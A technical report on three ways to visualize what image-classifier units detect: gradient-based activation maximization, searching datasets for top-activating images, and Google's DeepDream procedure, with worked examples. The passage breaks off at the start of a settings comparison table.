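# DeepDream, high-activation training images and generative priors: three ways to picture what an image classifier detects

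## What feature visualization asks of an image classifier

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding or making images that show what a part of a neural network responds to. The networks in this report are image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "gorilla" or "bell pepper". A classifier learns from labelled photographs, and nobody specifies what its internal parts should detect. To find out what a part detects, a researcher looks for pictures that make it respond strongly. These may be photographs from a collection, images built up from random pixels, or images generated by a second network trained to produce them.

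Feature visualization starts from a part of the network and produces a picture. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes it from attribution, which starts from a single photograph and maps the pixels responsible for the network's response to it. Some earlier papers used the name "feature visualization" for attribution.

### From pixels to scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer uses filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights, set during training. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each number in the patch by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch matches the filter's pattern. The network repeats this calculation across the whole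 image. Most networks replace negative sums with zero.

The result is a new grid with one number for each position of the filter. This grid is a channel, also called a feature map. Each number is an activation, and the element that outputs it is a neuron. A layer has many filters and therefore many channels, and the next layer's filters run over all of those channels at once. A "unit" is whichever element is being studied, whether a neuron, a channel or the output for a class.

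Some layers also shrink the grid. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time, and a pooling layer replaces each small block of numbers with its maximum or average. A neuron deep in the network therefore depends on a wide region of the original image, called its receptive field.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) used a typical image classifier in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. It takes images of 227 × 227 pixels, and its fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 × 13 activations each. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. None of the categories is "face", yet channel 151 of the fifth layer responds to the faces of people, cats and lions. The convolutional layers feed into a few layers that drop the spatial arrangement, and the last of these returns 1,000 numbers called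 logits, one per category. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

### One problem, three sets of images

Every method in this family tries to solve the same problem: find the image x in a set S that maximizes f(x), or in symbols

x* = arg max f(x), with x in S.

The function f measures the response of the chosen unit, and S is the set of images to search. If S is a dataset, we can run every image through the network and keep the ones with the highest f, which is simple but laborious. If S contains every possible grid of pixels, there are too many to try, so the search has to improve one image little by little. S can also be the set of images that a generator can produce, where a generator is a network that turns a short vector of numbers (a code) into a picture. The search then changes the code, and the generator produces the pixels from it.

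The formulation goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who called it activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They first considered picking the best images from the training or test set, then decided this restriction was unnecessary and let x be any image of a fixed overall magnitude. They used deep belief nets and stacked autoencoders, not convolutional classifiers, and small images, either handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or natural patches of 12 × 12. When they searched from nine random starting points for a unit, most searches ended at roughly the same pattern, but this was no longer true with patches of 20 × 20.

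Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They maximized the score of a class minus a penalty, λ‖x‖², that grows with the square of every pixel value. Such a penalty is a soft way of choosing S, because it lowers the scores of some images without excluding any. A built-in preference for certain kinds of images, whether written by hand or learned from data, is called a prior.

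### What to maximize

The choice of f determines what the picture shows. The table below follows Olah and colleagues' list. In it, A(i, j, c) is the activation of channel c at row i and column j of a layer, and s_k is the logit of class k.

| Target | f(x) | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | A(i, j, c) | The filter's pattern is present at one position |
| Channel | mean of A(i, j, c) over all i and j | The pattern is present in many places, or very strongly in a few |
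| Whole layer | sum of A(i, j, c)² over all i, j and c | Something in the layer responds strongly, no matter what |
| Class logit | s_k | There is much evidence for class k |
| Class probability | exp(s_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m) | There is more evidence for class k than for the other classes |

The same image maximizes both the mean and the sum of a channel's activations, because for images of the same size the two differ only by a constant factor. DeepDream, Google's 2015 method for exaggerating whatever a layer detects in a picture, uses the layer objective.

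To visualize a class, most researchers maximize its logit rather than its probability. Simonyan and colleagues gave the usual reason, that a class's probability can rise because the logits of other classes fall. Suppose three classes each have a logit of 2, and so a probability of one third. If a change to the image leaves the first logit at 2 and lowers the other two to −3, the first class's probability rises to 0.99. The image now contains less of the other two classes but no more of the first. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing probabilities, but the results were not visually prominent.

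This explanation may be wrong, or at least incomplete. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that the formula for how the probability changes with the image includes the probability itself as a multiplier. With 1,000 equally likely classes, that multiplier is 0.001, so the search barely moves at the start. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes the multiplier, and they report that it works well, even though the logarithm rewards suppressing the other classes just as much. However, Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent reformulation and found it no better than raw probabilities.

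The practice continues despite doubts about its justification. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still uses logits, based on the older argument. But maximizing a logit ignores competition from other classes. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximizes the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the "impala" logit too, because the two antelopes look alike. The image then shows little of what distinguishes a hartebeest.

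### Climbing the gradient

To improve an image little by little, one needs to know which way to change each pixel. The gradient of f supplies this. It is a list with one entry for every number in the image, and each entry gives the rate at which f would rise if that number alone went up slightly. The network can compute the whole list in one backward pass through its layers, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights. In gradient ascent the weights stay frozen and the image moves:

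new x = x + (step size) × (gradient of f at x).

The same gradient is also used for attribution. Simonyan and colleagues computed it once, for a real photograph, and displayed the size of its entries as a "saliency map" of the pixels that most influence the class score. Activation maximization instead follows the gradient for many steps and displays the resulting image.

A unit with four inputs shows what can go wrong. Its inputs are four neighbouring gray pixels in a row, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and its weights are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). On the smooth patch (0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5), the activation is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Since the unit only multiplies and adds, its gradient is the list of weights, whatever the patch. One step of size 1 along the gradient gives (1.1, 0.1, 1.0, 0.0), which has an activation of 1 and a first pixel already brighter than white. A second gives (1.6,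 −0.4, 1.5, −0.5), with an activation of 2. Each further step adds 1 to the activation and increases the contrast between the light and dark stripes, without limit.

The stripes accurately show what this unit detects. A unit deep in a classifier is harder to interpret. It may respond to dog faces in every photograph tested and also, through thousands of intermediate weights, to fine pixel patterns that rarely occur in photographs. Gradient ascent will add those patterns to the image as readily as it will draw a dog. Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and maximized a standard classifier's "bell pepper" output without any constraint. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only noise. Such noise is mostly high-frequency, meaning that brightness and color change sharply from one pixel to the next.

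### Where the noise comes from

Part of the cause is the large number of inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) consider a unit that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size m, changing every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the activation by ε × m × n. For the four-pixel unit and an ε of 0.01, the increase is 0.02. A unit with the same average weight size on all 154,587 numbers of a 227 × 227 color image would gain about 773 from the same invisible change.

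Real networks are not linear, though, and how far the argument applies to them is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports tests in which networks responded in markedly non-linear ways even to small changes to an image. The networks were more non-linear along the direction that Goodfellow and colleagues recommend than along random directions.

The layers that shrink the grid also add a regular pattern to the gradient. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Smooth Deep Saliency* with a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, applied with a stride of 2 to a blank 16 × 16 image. Because the filter moves two pixels at a time, each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else, a pattern that does not depend on the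 content of the image. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights in turn, and its gradient would be their sum, 2.

A filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers some pixels twice as often as their neighbours along each axis, and so up to four times as often in two dimensions. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace checkerboard patterns in gradients to this uneven overlap. In the extreme case, a single-pixel filter with a stride of 2 skips three quarters of its input. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that two widely used classifiers, ResNet34 and ResNet50, contain such filters, which pass gradient only to the remaining quarter.

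Max pooling is similarly selective, since it passes the gradient only to the largest number in each block. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested its effect in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They were studying attribution, which uses the same gradient. In a ResNet50, the share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer, and replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced it. An untrained network showed a similar trend, which is good evidence that much of the noise comes from the architecture and not from what the classifier has learned.

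Training may still contribute to these patterns. Yosinski and colleagues observed that first-layer filters for coarse edges had average activations about 17 times as high as filters for fine ones (90 against 5.4). They tentatively suggest that later layers compensate with larger weights on the fine filters, which would amplify fine detail on the backward pass. Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why the patterns form.

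The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier changes its label. Nearly the same procedure produces both. If gradient ascent on the "ostrich" score starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of random pixels, an imperceptible change can be enough to make the network label the bus an ostrich. So an unconstrained search shows that a particular image excites a unit, but not how the unit behaves on photographs.

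### From weak to strong constraints

The methods differ mostly in how they keep the search away from such images. Olah and colleagues order them from weak to strong constraint, with unconstrained ascent at the weak end.

The next option is to penalize high frequencies, for instance by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image slightly after every step. This suppresses noise, but also the sharp edges that real objects have. A heavy penalty would prevent a visualization of the four-pixel unit from ever showing the one pattern that unit detects.

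Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions does not. For example, moving the striped patch (1.1, 0.1, 1.0, 0.0) by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, drops its activation from 1 to −1. DeepDream's jitter works this way. Some methods also describe the image as a sum of waves (a Fourier parameterization) and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues are not sure that this counts as a constraint, since it may only change the route the search takes.

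Learned priors are stronger. A generator trained on photographs restricts the search to images that resemble photographs, and the results are the most realistic of any synthetic method. However, the generator makes it hard to tell which details came from the classifier and which came from the generator itself.

The strongest constraint is to consider only images from the dataset. These are all real, so this kind of noise cannot arise, but they can contain misleading correlations. If the photographs that activate a unit most all show a bird on a branch, the unit may detect birds or branches, and we cannot tell which from the photographs alone. A search that can generate either one without the other could distinguish these possibilities, provided it does not end in noise.

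## Searching a dataset for the images that activate a unit most

The most direct way to picture what a unit detects is to look at the real photographs that activate it most. For one channel, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every image in the collection through the network and record the channel's grid of activations.
2. Reduce each grid to one number, usually its maximum or its mean.
3. Sort the images by this number and keep the top k. The studies below use values of k from 9 to 60.
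4. In each of these images, find the position with the highest activation and crop the image to that position's receptive field.
5. Display the k crops side by side.

The search needs no gradients, only one forward pass per image, and that pass also gives the activations of every other channel in the network. Step 2 reduces the storage needed. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 activations, so 50,000 images produce about 5 billion numbers. Keeping one number per channel for each image leaves about 100 million.

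### Maximum or mean

Using the maximum rather than the mean in step 2 can reverse the ranking. In a channel with a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 positions, one image might produce an activation of 9 at a single position and 0 everywhere else, so its maximum is 9 and its mean is 9/196, or about 0.05. Another image might produce an activation of 1 at every position, so its maximum and mean are both 1. The first image ranks higher by maximum but lower by mean.

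Ranking images by a channel's maximum activation favours those with one clear instance of a pattern, however small, such as a face in the corner of a street scene, while ranking by the mean favours patterns that fill the frame, such as fur or grass. A good reason to prefer the mean in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet is that the network averages each channel there before it computes the logits, so only the average affects the class scores.

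However, ranking by the mean works poorly with the cropping in step 4. If an image ranks high because of moderate activations everywhere, a crop around the strongest position shows only a small part of what raised the mean. One solution is to skip the crop. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranks 50,000 images by a neuron's mean activation and displays the top 20 with heatmaps of where the neuron responded.

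### Which part of the photograph matters

The architecture determines the size of the receptive field. A layer with filters w positions wide adds (w − 1) × j pixels to the field's width, where j is the distance in the original image between neighbouring positions of the layer below. AlexNet, the 2012 classifier whose design many of these studies copied, starts with filters 11 pixels wide that move 4 pixels at a time, so its first receptive field is 11 pixels wide and j is 4 for the next layer. That layer pools blocks 3 positions wide with a stride of 2, which widens the field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels and doubles j to 8. By the last pooling layer, the field is 195 pixels wide in an image 227 pixels wide, so the crop removes very little.

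Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, dealt with this by pairing each crop with a second picture. They used a network similar to AlexNet and found each channel's nine strongest activations over the ImageNet validation set, which is separate from the training images. For each activation, they set all others in the layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse, projecting it back to the pixels to show which structures in the crop had produced it. This projection is a form of attribution. In one fifth-layer channel, the nine crops seem to have little in common, but the projections show that the channel responds to the grass in the background. Someone who saw only the crops would probably have looked for a shared object in the foreground.

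Their grids also show how the patterns change with depth. Channels in the second layer respond to corners and combinations of edge and color, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the fourth to dog faces or birds' legs. In the fifth layer, some channels respond to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many different poses. Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the image that activated each channel most during training. The picture sometimes changed abruptly because a different photograph had become the strongest, which is one reason to display several images.

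Another approach is to search through parts of images from the start. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) did this with R-CNN, the object detector they introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. R-CNN marks rectangles that might contain an object, then runs a convolutional network on each one. To visualize a unit, the researchers ranked about 10 million of these rectangles by the unit's activation, removed any that overlapped a higher-ranked one, and showed the top 16. Without the removal step, nearly identical crops of a single dog could fill the display.

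The top regions were shown separately because averaging them into one picture would hide the differences between them. These regions were enough to reveal that one unit responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. It is an early example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things. Other units responded to people, text or red blobs.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured which part of an image affects a unit instead of calculating which part could. They covered an 11 × 11 pixel square of the image with a random patch and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They repeated this at positions three pixels apart, which took about 5,000 altered copies per image. The changes form a map with large values where the covered pixels mattered. They centred each map from a unit's top images on the position of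 the strongest activation, then averaged the maps.

In the last pooling layer, the regions Zhou and colleagues found averaged about 72 pixels wide, much smaller than the theoretical 195, so a standard crop has roughly seven times the area of the part that matters. In the first pooling layer the two widths were nearly equal, at 17.8 and 19 pixels. Finding these regions for 60 top images would take 300,000 forward passes, more than the search itself, which covered about 200,000 images.

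### From pictures to labels

A classifier can have thousands of channels, and studying a grid of photographs for each one is tedious. Much of the later work therefore tries to summarize each grid with a short label.

Zhou and colleagues paid online workers to name what each unit detects. They used the measured regions to cut out the relevant part of each top image, and showed a worker 60 cutouts for each unit. The worker named what the cutouts had in common, marked any that did not fit, and placed the label in one of six categories, from simple colors to whole scenes. Each set also included three images that did not belong, which the worker had to identify as a check on attention. The share of cutouts that fit the label is the unit's precision. In each layer, about 60% of units had a precision above 75%.

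"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" compares two networks with the same architecture, one trained to classify objects from ImageNet and the other to classify scenes from 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene classifier had more object detectors than the object classifier, although its training photographs had no object labels. Its last pooling layer had 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a different type of lamp.

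The number of units that detected an object correlated more with how well the object distinguishes one scene from another (0.84) than with how often it appears in scenes (0.54). But 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects, so object detectors are only part of how the network recognizes scenes.

Images can also be ranked by the total activation they produce in a whole layer. Zhou and colleagues did this for an object classifier and a scene classifier, using roughly equal numbers of object photographs from ImageNet and scene photographs, and found the top 100 images for each layer. In the second pooling layer, the two networks had similar results, with 55% of the top images coming from ImageNet for the object classifier and 47% for the scene classifier. In the last layer before the output, the figures were 78% and 24%.

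*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with Broden, a collection of images that people had already labelled, mostly pixel by pixel. Broden covers over a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. For each channel, the method finds the threshold T that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. On a 13 × 13 grid, that is slightly less than one position per image on average, so the method uses far more than a handful of top images.

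Next, they enlarged each activation grid to the size of its image and marked every pixel where the value reached T. Call the set of marked pixels M, and call the set of pixels that people labelled with a given concept L. The score is the overlap between the two, known as intersection over union:

IoU = (number of pixels in both M and L) / (number of pixels in M, L or both).

Both counts cover all images that have labels of the relevant type. If M has 1,000 pixels, L has 2,000 and they share 200, the score is 200/2,800, or about 0.07. Bau and colleagues treat a channel as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the channel with the one that has the highest score.

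M is small by design, so even a cut-off of 0.04 can be hard to reach. Suppose M covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 20%. Even if every pixel of M lies inside the concept, the score is only 0.5/20 = 0.025, and the channel fails. The test is therefore biased against concepts that take up a lot of space.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters each unit's label with the 15 patches that activated the unit most strongly in a scene classifier. For the units that people could interpret in the fifth convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, since Broden has too few concepts for simple colors and textures. A unit can score well only for concepts in Broden, no matter how clear its top images are.

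With an automatic score, researchers can also test whether single channels are the right things to visualize. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of one layer with random mixtures of them, which contain the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which is good evidence that the channels are more interpretable than arbitrary combinations. A later study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), found that the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a deeper scene classifier matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors.

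### Labels from vision-language models

Researchers can now describe what a unit detects without using images with labelled pixels. They can show the images that activate it most to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and returns text. Or they can use CLIP, a network that turns images and phrases into vectors and gives similar vectors to an image and a phrase that describes it.

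In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) compared several labelling methods on two classifiers, ResNet50 and ResNet101. They chose the 200 channels with the highest mean activation in a late layer of each network. For each channel, they ranked the ImageNet validation images by the spatial mean of the channel's activation and kept the top 30. The candidate labels were the class names from a larger version of ImageNet. In some tests they added labels written by InternVL3, a vision-language model.

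Each label was tested with pictures of it made by an image generator. The label's score is the channel's mean activation on those pictures divided by the channel's highest activation on any of the photographs. A score of 100% would mean that the generated pictures activate the channel as strongly, on average, as the top photograph does. SemanticLens, an existing method that averages the CLIP vectors of the top images and picks the closest label, scored 28.2% on ResNet50 and 35.3% on ResNet101.

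Their own method pairs each top image with a similar image that activates the channel less than average. Suppose a channel detects cartons, and one of its top images shows a cat in a carton. In a simplified CLIP with two directions, the image's vector might be 0.8 for "cat" and 0.6 for "carton", so "cat" looks like the better label. The paired image shows a cat without a carton, and its vector is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "carton". The method multiplies the second vector by the two vectors' dot product, which is 0.8, and subtracts the result from the first vector. This leaves 0 for "cat" and 0.6 for "carton".

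With this subtraction, the scores rose to 34.4% on ResNet50 and 37.1% on ResNet101. Adding labels from InternVL3, which was given both the top images and the paired ones, raised them to 41.2% and 41.7%. Even the best labels therefore produce images that activate the channel at less than half of its maximum. The subtraction can also remove too much. For one unit whose top images show elephants, the paired images showed other animals from the same habitat, and the resulting label was "elephant tree".

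That unit was a feature from a sparse autoencoder, not a channel. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature stands for only one thing. Each feature has its own activations, so researchers can rank images for it as they would for a channel. Sharma (2026) did this for a classifier of aircraft types in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Several features matched recognizable parts of aircraft, but some features still stood for more than one thing, and the method showed only roughly where in an image a pattern was.

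It is unclear whether these features are easier to label than channels. Bouanani and colleagues also tested two types of sparse autoencoder on CLIP, using the same list of class names and the same subtraction. One type scored 57.2%, far above the ResNet channels, while the other scored 34.7%, about the same as ResNet50. Because CLIP is a different network, even the higher score may be partly due to CLIP itself.

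The choice of top images also matters when a vision-language model labels features automatically, because near-duplicates give the model little extra information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) takes the top 20 images for each feature and gives the model only five, chosen to be as different from each other as possible.

### Sampling the whole range of activations

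The top 30 images out of 50,000 are 0.06% of the collection. Suppose a channel's activation is about 10 for dachshunds and about 5 for all other dogs. If the collection has enough dachshunds, they will fill the top 30, and the channel will look like a dachshund detector. A polysemantic unit can likewise be mistaken for a detector of one pattern if that pattern activates it more than the others. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in the classifier GoogLeNet that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. If the cars had produced somewhat weaker activations, they would not have appeared in a short list of top images.

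The search computes an activation for every image, so it is easy to look further down the ranking. One can divide the range between zero and the highest activation into equal bands and draw a few images at random from each. Drawing at random from the whole dataset works less well, since most images barely activate a typical unit. *Feature Visualization* describes this access to intermediate activations as a big advantage over optimization, which usually produces only an extreme example.

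The top images are also a weak test of a label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that asking people whether a label fits the top images measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the labelled concept. For the dachshund channel, "animal" would get a perfect score, even though most photographs of animals barely activate the channel.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They measured the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across the whole ImageNet validation set. Judging every image would have cost about $600 per label, so they had two workers judge 90 images per label. They chose the images to include many where the unit was active and the concept was likely to appear, then corrected the calculation for this uneven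 sampling. The full study cost $720 and covered five labelling methods, each applied to 100 units from ResNet50 and 100 from a vision transformer, a different type of classifier.

Linear Explanations, which fits its labels to the whole range of activations, did best on both networks. On ResNet50, its labels had an average correlation of 0.18 with the activations, while the other methods scored between 0.12 and 0.16. MAIA, an automated agent based on a language model, scored lowest. It can also generate and edit images to test its guesses, and using it to label the 100 ResNet50 units cost about $65.

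Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations won because the other four methods concentrate on the highest activations. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways, and the study did not isolate this one. On ResNet50, the lead over the second-best method was only slightly larger than the margin of error. Two of the study's authors, Oikarinen and Weng, also developed Linear Explanations, which may be relevant. Another method that uses the whole range of activations, dividing each unit's activations into five groups and explaining each separately, still did poorly in their automated comparison, probably because it relies on Broden's limited list of concepts.

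One result offers limited support for using the top images. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared explanations based on five top images with those based on five random ones. For neurons that respond to images, the explanations from top images scored slightly higher (0.160 versus 0.140). But the study tested both sets of explanations on other images from the top 20, so the scores provide little evidence about weaker activations. It also did not try images deliberately spread across the activation range, and it studied vision-language models, not classifiers.

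### When the right image is missing

The search can only return images that are in the collection. Companies often publish a network without its training images, and medical images are often private. Another collection can replace them if it contains similar things, and several of the studies above used images from outside the training set. However, the display will show nine photographs for a channel even if the collection lacks the pattern that the channel detects, and those photographs may still have something in common. Girshick and colleagues printed the activation next to each region, which makes it easier to notice when the best responses are weak.

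Even the full training set may not contain the photograph needed to tell what a feature detects. Bouanani and colleagues describe a feature for which nearly all the top images show a spider on a web. Methods that rely on the top images alone labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". But the fifth image shows a web with no spider, and pictures of webs activated the feature strongly. Without that photograph, nothing in the top images would have suggested that the spider was just correlated context.

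Some questions are about images that no dataset is likely to contain, such as how a particular photograph would have to change for a second unit to respond to it as well. A search can answer this only if the dataset happens to contain both versions of the photograph, but gradient ascent can start from the original and make the change.

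## DeepDream: amplifying what a layer detects in a picture

DeepDream starts from a photograph, measures how one layer of a classifier responds to it, and changes the pixels to strengthen that response. It comes from *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post from June 2015 (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). The post also described a procedure for drawing a class from noise, which did not become part of DeepDream.

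### Bananas, dumbbells and clouds

To draw a class such as "banana", Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and used activation maximization. This method alone gave poor results, but it worked once they added a prior that made neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in photographs.

In the best-known result, the images generated for the class "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. As with the spider and its web, top-ranked photographs alone could not show whether the arms mattered to the classifier. Gradient ascent draws only what raises the score, so the presence of arms in the generated images is evidence that they mattered. But the post does not report how the network classified photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor, so we cannot tell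 how much it relied on the arms.

To enhance a photograph, the user chooses a layer rather than a class, and the procedure strengthens whatever that layer already detects. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the procedure makes it look more like one. The layer then responds more strongly on the next pass, and eventually a detailed bird appears.

Two weeks later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released code for this procedure in *DeepDream*, which gave the procedure its name. Users could supply their own picture, choose the layers and the number of iterations, and use a different network. Google's *deepdream* repository has been read-only since December 2023. The code is short enough to go through in full.

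### One step of the ascent

The released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this 22-layer classifier, which is built from blocks that apply filters of several sizes side by side and stack the resulting channels. The notebook's default target is the output of a middle block, inception_4c/output, which has 512 channels. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each channel has 14 × 14 activations, so neighbouring activations correspond to positions 16 pixels apart in the image.

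Each step of the ascent works as follows:

1. Pick a random horizontal shift and a random vertical shift, each between −32 and 32 pixels, and move the image by that much. Pixels that leave at one edge come back at the opposite edge.
2. Run the image forward through the network and stop at the chosen layer.
3. Set the gradient at that layer equal to the layer's activations.
4. Run the backward pass, which converts this into a gradient for every number in the image.
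5. Divide the gradient by its average absolute value, multiply it by 1.5, and add the result to the image.
6. Shift the image back and clip every value to the range from 0 to 255.

The random shift, or jitter, keeps position-dependent noise from building up. The layer's positions are 16 pixels apart, so shifts of up to 32 pixels cover every alignment between the image and the layer's grid.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) adopted jitter in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. They explain that it counteracts the heavy shrinking in a network's early layers and generally makes images crisper. Their shifts were much smaller than DeepDream's, at most 3 pixels for a layer whose positions are 16 pixels apart. When they maximized the "tree frog" output of AlexNet, jitter produced larger and sharper structures. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016),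 images made with jitter still have unnatural colors and repeated fragments that do not form a sensible whole.

Step 5 scales the gradient so that, before clipping, the average change to each number in the image is 1.5 gray levels out of 255, ignoring sign. This holds for any image and any layer. For example, suppose an image has only four numbers and the gradient is (0.002, −0.001, 0.004, −0.001). The average absolute value is 0.002, so the code multiplies the gradient by 1.5/0.002 = 750 and changes the image by (1.5, −0.75, 3, −0.75). Without this scaling, the user would have to find a new step size for each layer, because raw gradients can be far larger in one layer than in another.

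Clipping prevents the runaway contrast of the four-pixel unit. To limit high frequencies, the notebook relies on jitter, a small number of steps, and working at several image sizes, rather than on a penalty.

### Why strong responses grow

Step 3 looks odd, because it uses the activations themselves as a gradient. It follows from the layer objective, the sum of squared activations. Take half of that sum:

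f = ½ × sum of A(i, j, c)² over all i, j and c.

If one activation A rises slightly, f rises at a rate of A. The gradient of f at the layer is therefore the list of activations, which is what the code copies in. The backward pass then combines the neurons' separate effects on each pixel:

gradient at a pixel = sum over all neurons of (the neuron's activation) × (the rate at which that activation rises with the pixel).

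A neuron with an activation of 4 thus has four times the weight of one with an activation of 1. The notebook describes its objective as the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The gradient of the L2 norm is the same list of activations divided by a single number, and step 5 cancels that number, so either description leads to the same image.

An example with two neurons shows how the feedback loop works. Suppose that brightening a pixel by 1 raises a bird-detecting neuron's activation by 1 and lowers a dog-detecting neuron's by 1. In the photograph, the bird neuron's activation is 4 and the dog neuron's is 1. The gradient at the pixel is 4 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 3, so the pixel gets brighter. After it brightens by 0.5, the activations are 4.5 and 0.5, and the gradient is 4. After another 0.5, the activations are 5 and 0, so the gradient is 5 and the dog neuron no longer affects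 it.

GoogLeNet replaces negative sums with zero, so many neurons in the layer start at exactly 0 and contribute nothing to the gradient. If none of the neurons that detect a pattern are active at the start, the pattern can appear only if changes made to strengthen other neurons happen to activate one that detects it. This is one reason why DeepDream produces different patterns from the same layer in different photographs.

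### Octaves

A layer's filters cover a fixed number of pixels, so gradient ascent at one image size tends to produce patterns of one size. DeepDream therefore repeats the ascent at several sizes, called octaves, from the smallest to the largest. By default there are four octaves, each 1.4 times as wide and as high as the one before, with 10 steps in each. The notebook's example is a photograph of clouds, 575 pixels high and 1,024 wide:

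| Octave | Image size | Steps so far | Later enlargement of its patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 × 373 | 10 | 2.74 times |
| 2 | 294 × 522 | 20 | 1.96 times |
| 3 | 411 × 731 | 30 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 575 × 1,024 | 40 | none |

A face 60 pixels wide that appears in the first octave will be about 165 pixels wide in the finished picture. Later octaves add smaller patterns on top. GoogLeNet's training images were 224 × 224 pixels, so an object as high as the picture in the first octave is about as large as one that filled a training image. The small octaves also help suppress noise, because any change made at 210 × 373 pixels becomes smooth when the code enlarges it.

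The network can process all four sizes because its filters can slide over a grid of any size, and the code stops before the final layers, which need a fixed input size. The extra octaves add relatively little computation, since all four together contain only 1.9 times as many pixels as the last one alone.

Between octaves, the code enlarges only the detail it has added, so the photograph stays sharp. Suppose a patch of sky has a gray level of 120 in the first octave and the ascent raises it to 150. The code subtracts the photograph and stores the difference, 30. It then enlarges the grid of differences to 294 × 522 pixels and adds it to a copy of the photograph at that size. If the copy has a gray level of 128 in the same place, the second octave starts from 158 there.

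The patterns lose much of their effect when the image is enlarged. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), a version for the Keras library, prints the objective's value at every step. In the smallest octave, the value rises from 0.45 for the untouched photograph to 5.69 after 19 steps. The code then enlarges the image by a factor of 1.4, and the value drops to 1.11. If the photograph scores about the same at both sizes, the enlarged patterns retain only about an eighth of the gain, and the next octave has to build up the rest again at its own scale.

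### Changing the recipe

The name DeepDream now covers several versions with different settings. *DeepDream*, a tutorial for the TensorFlow software library, has a different objective from the original as well as different numerical settings. Both later versions use InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet whose blocks have names such as mixed3.

| Setting | *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* | fchollet | TensorFlow |
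|---|---|---|---|
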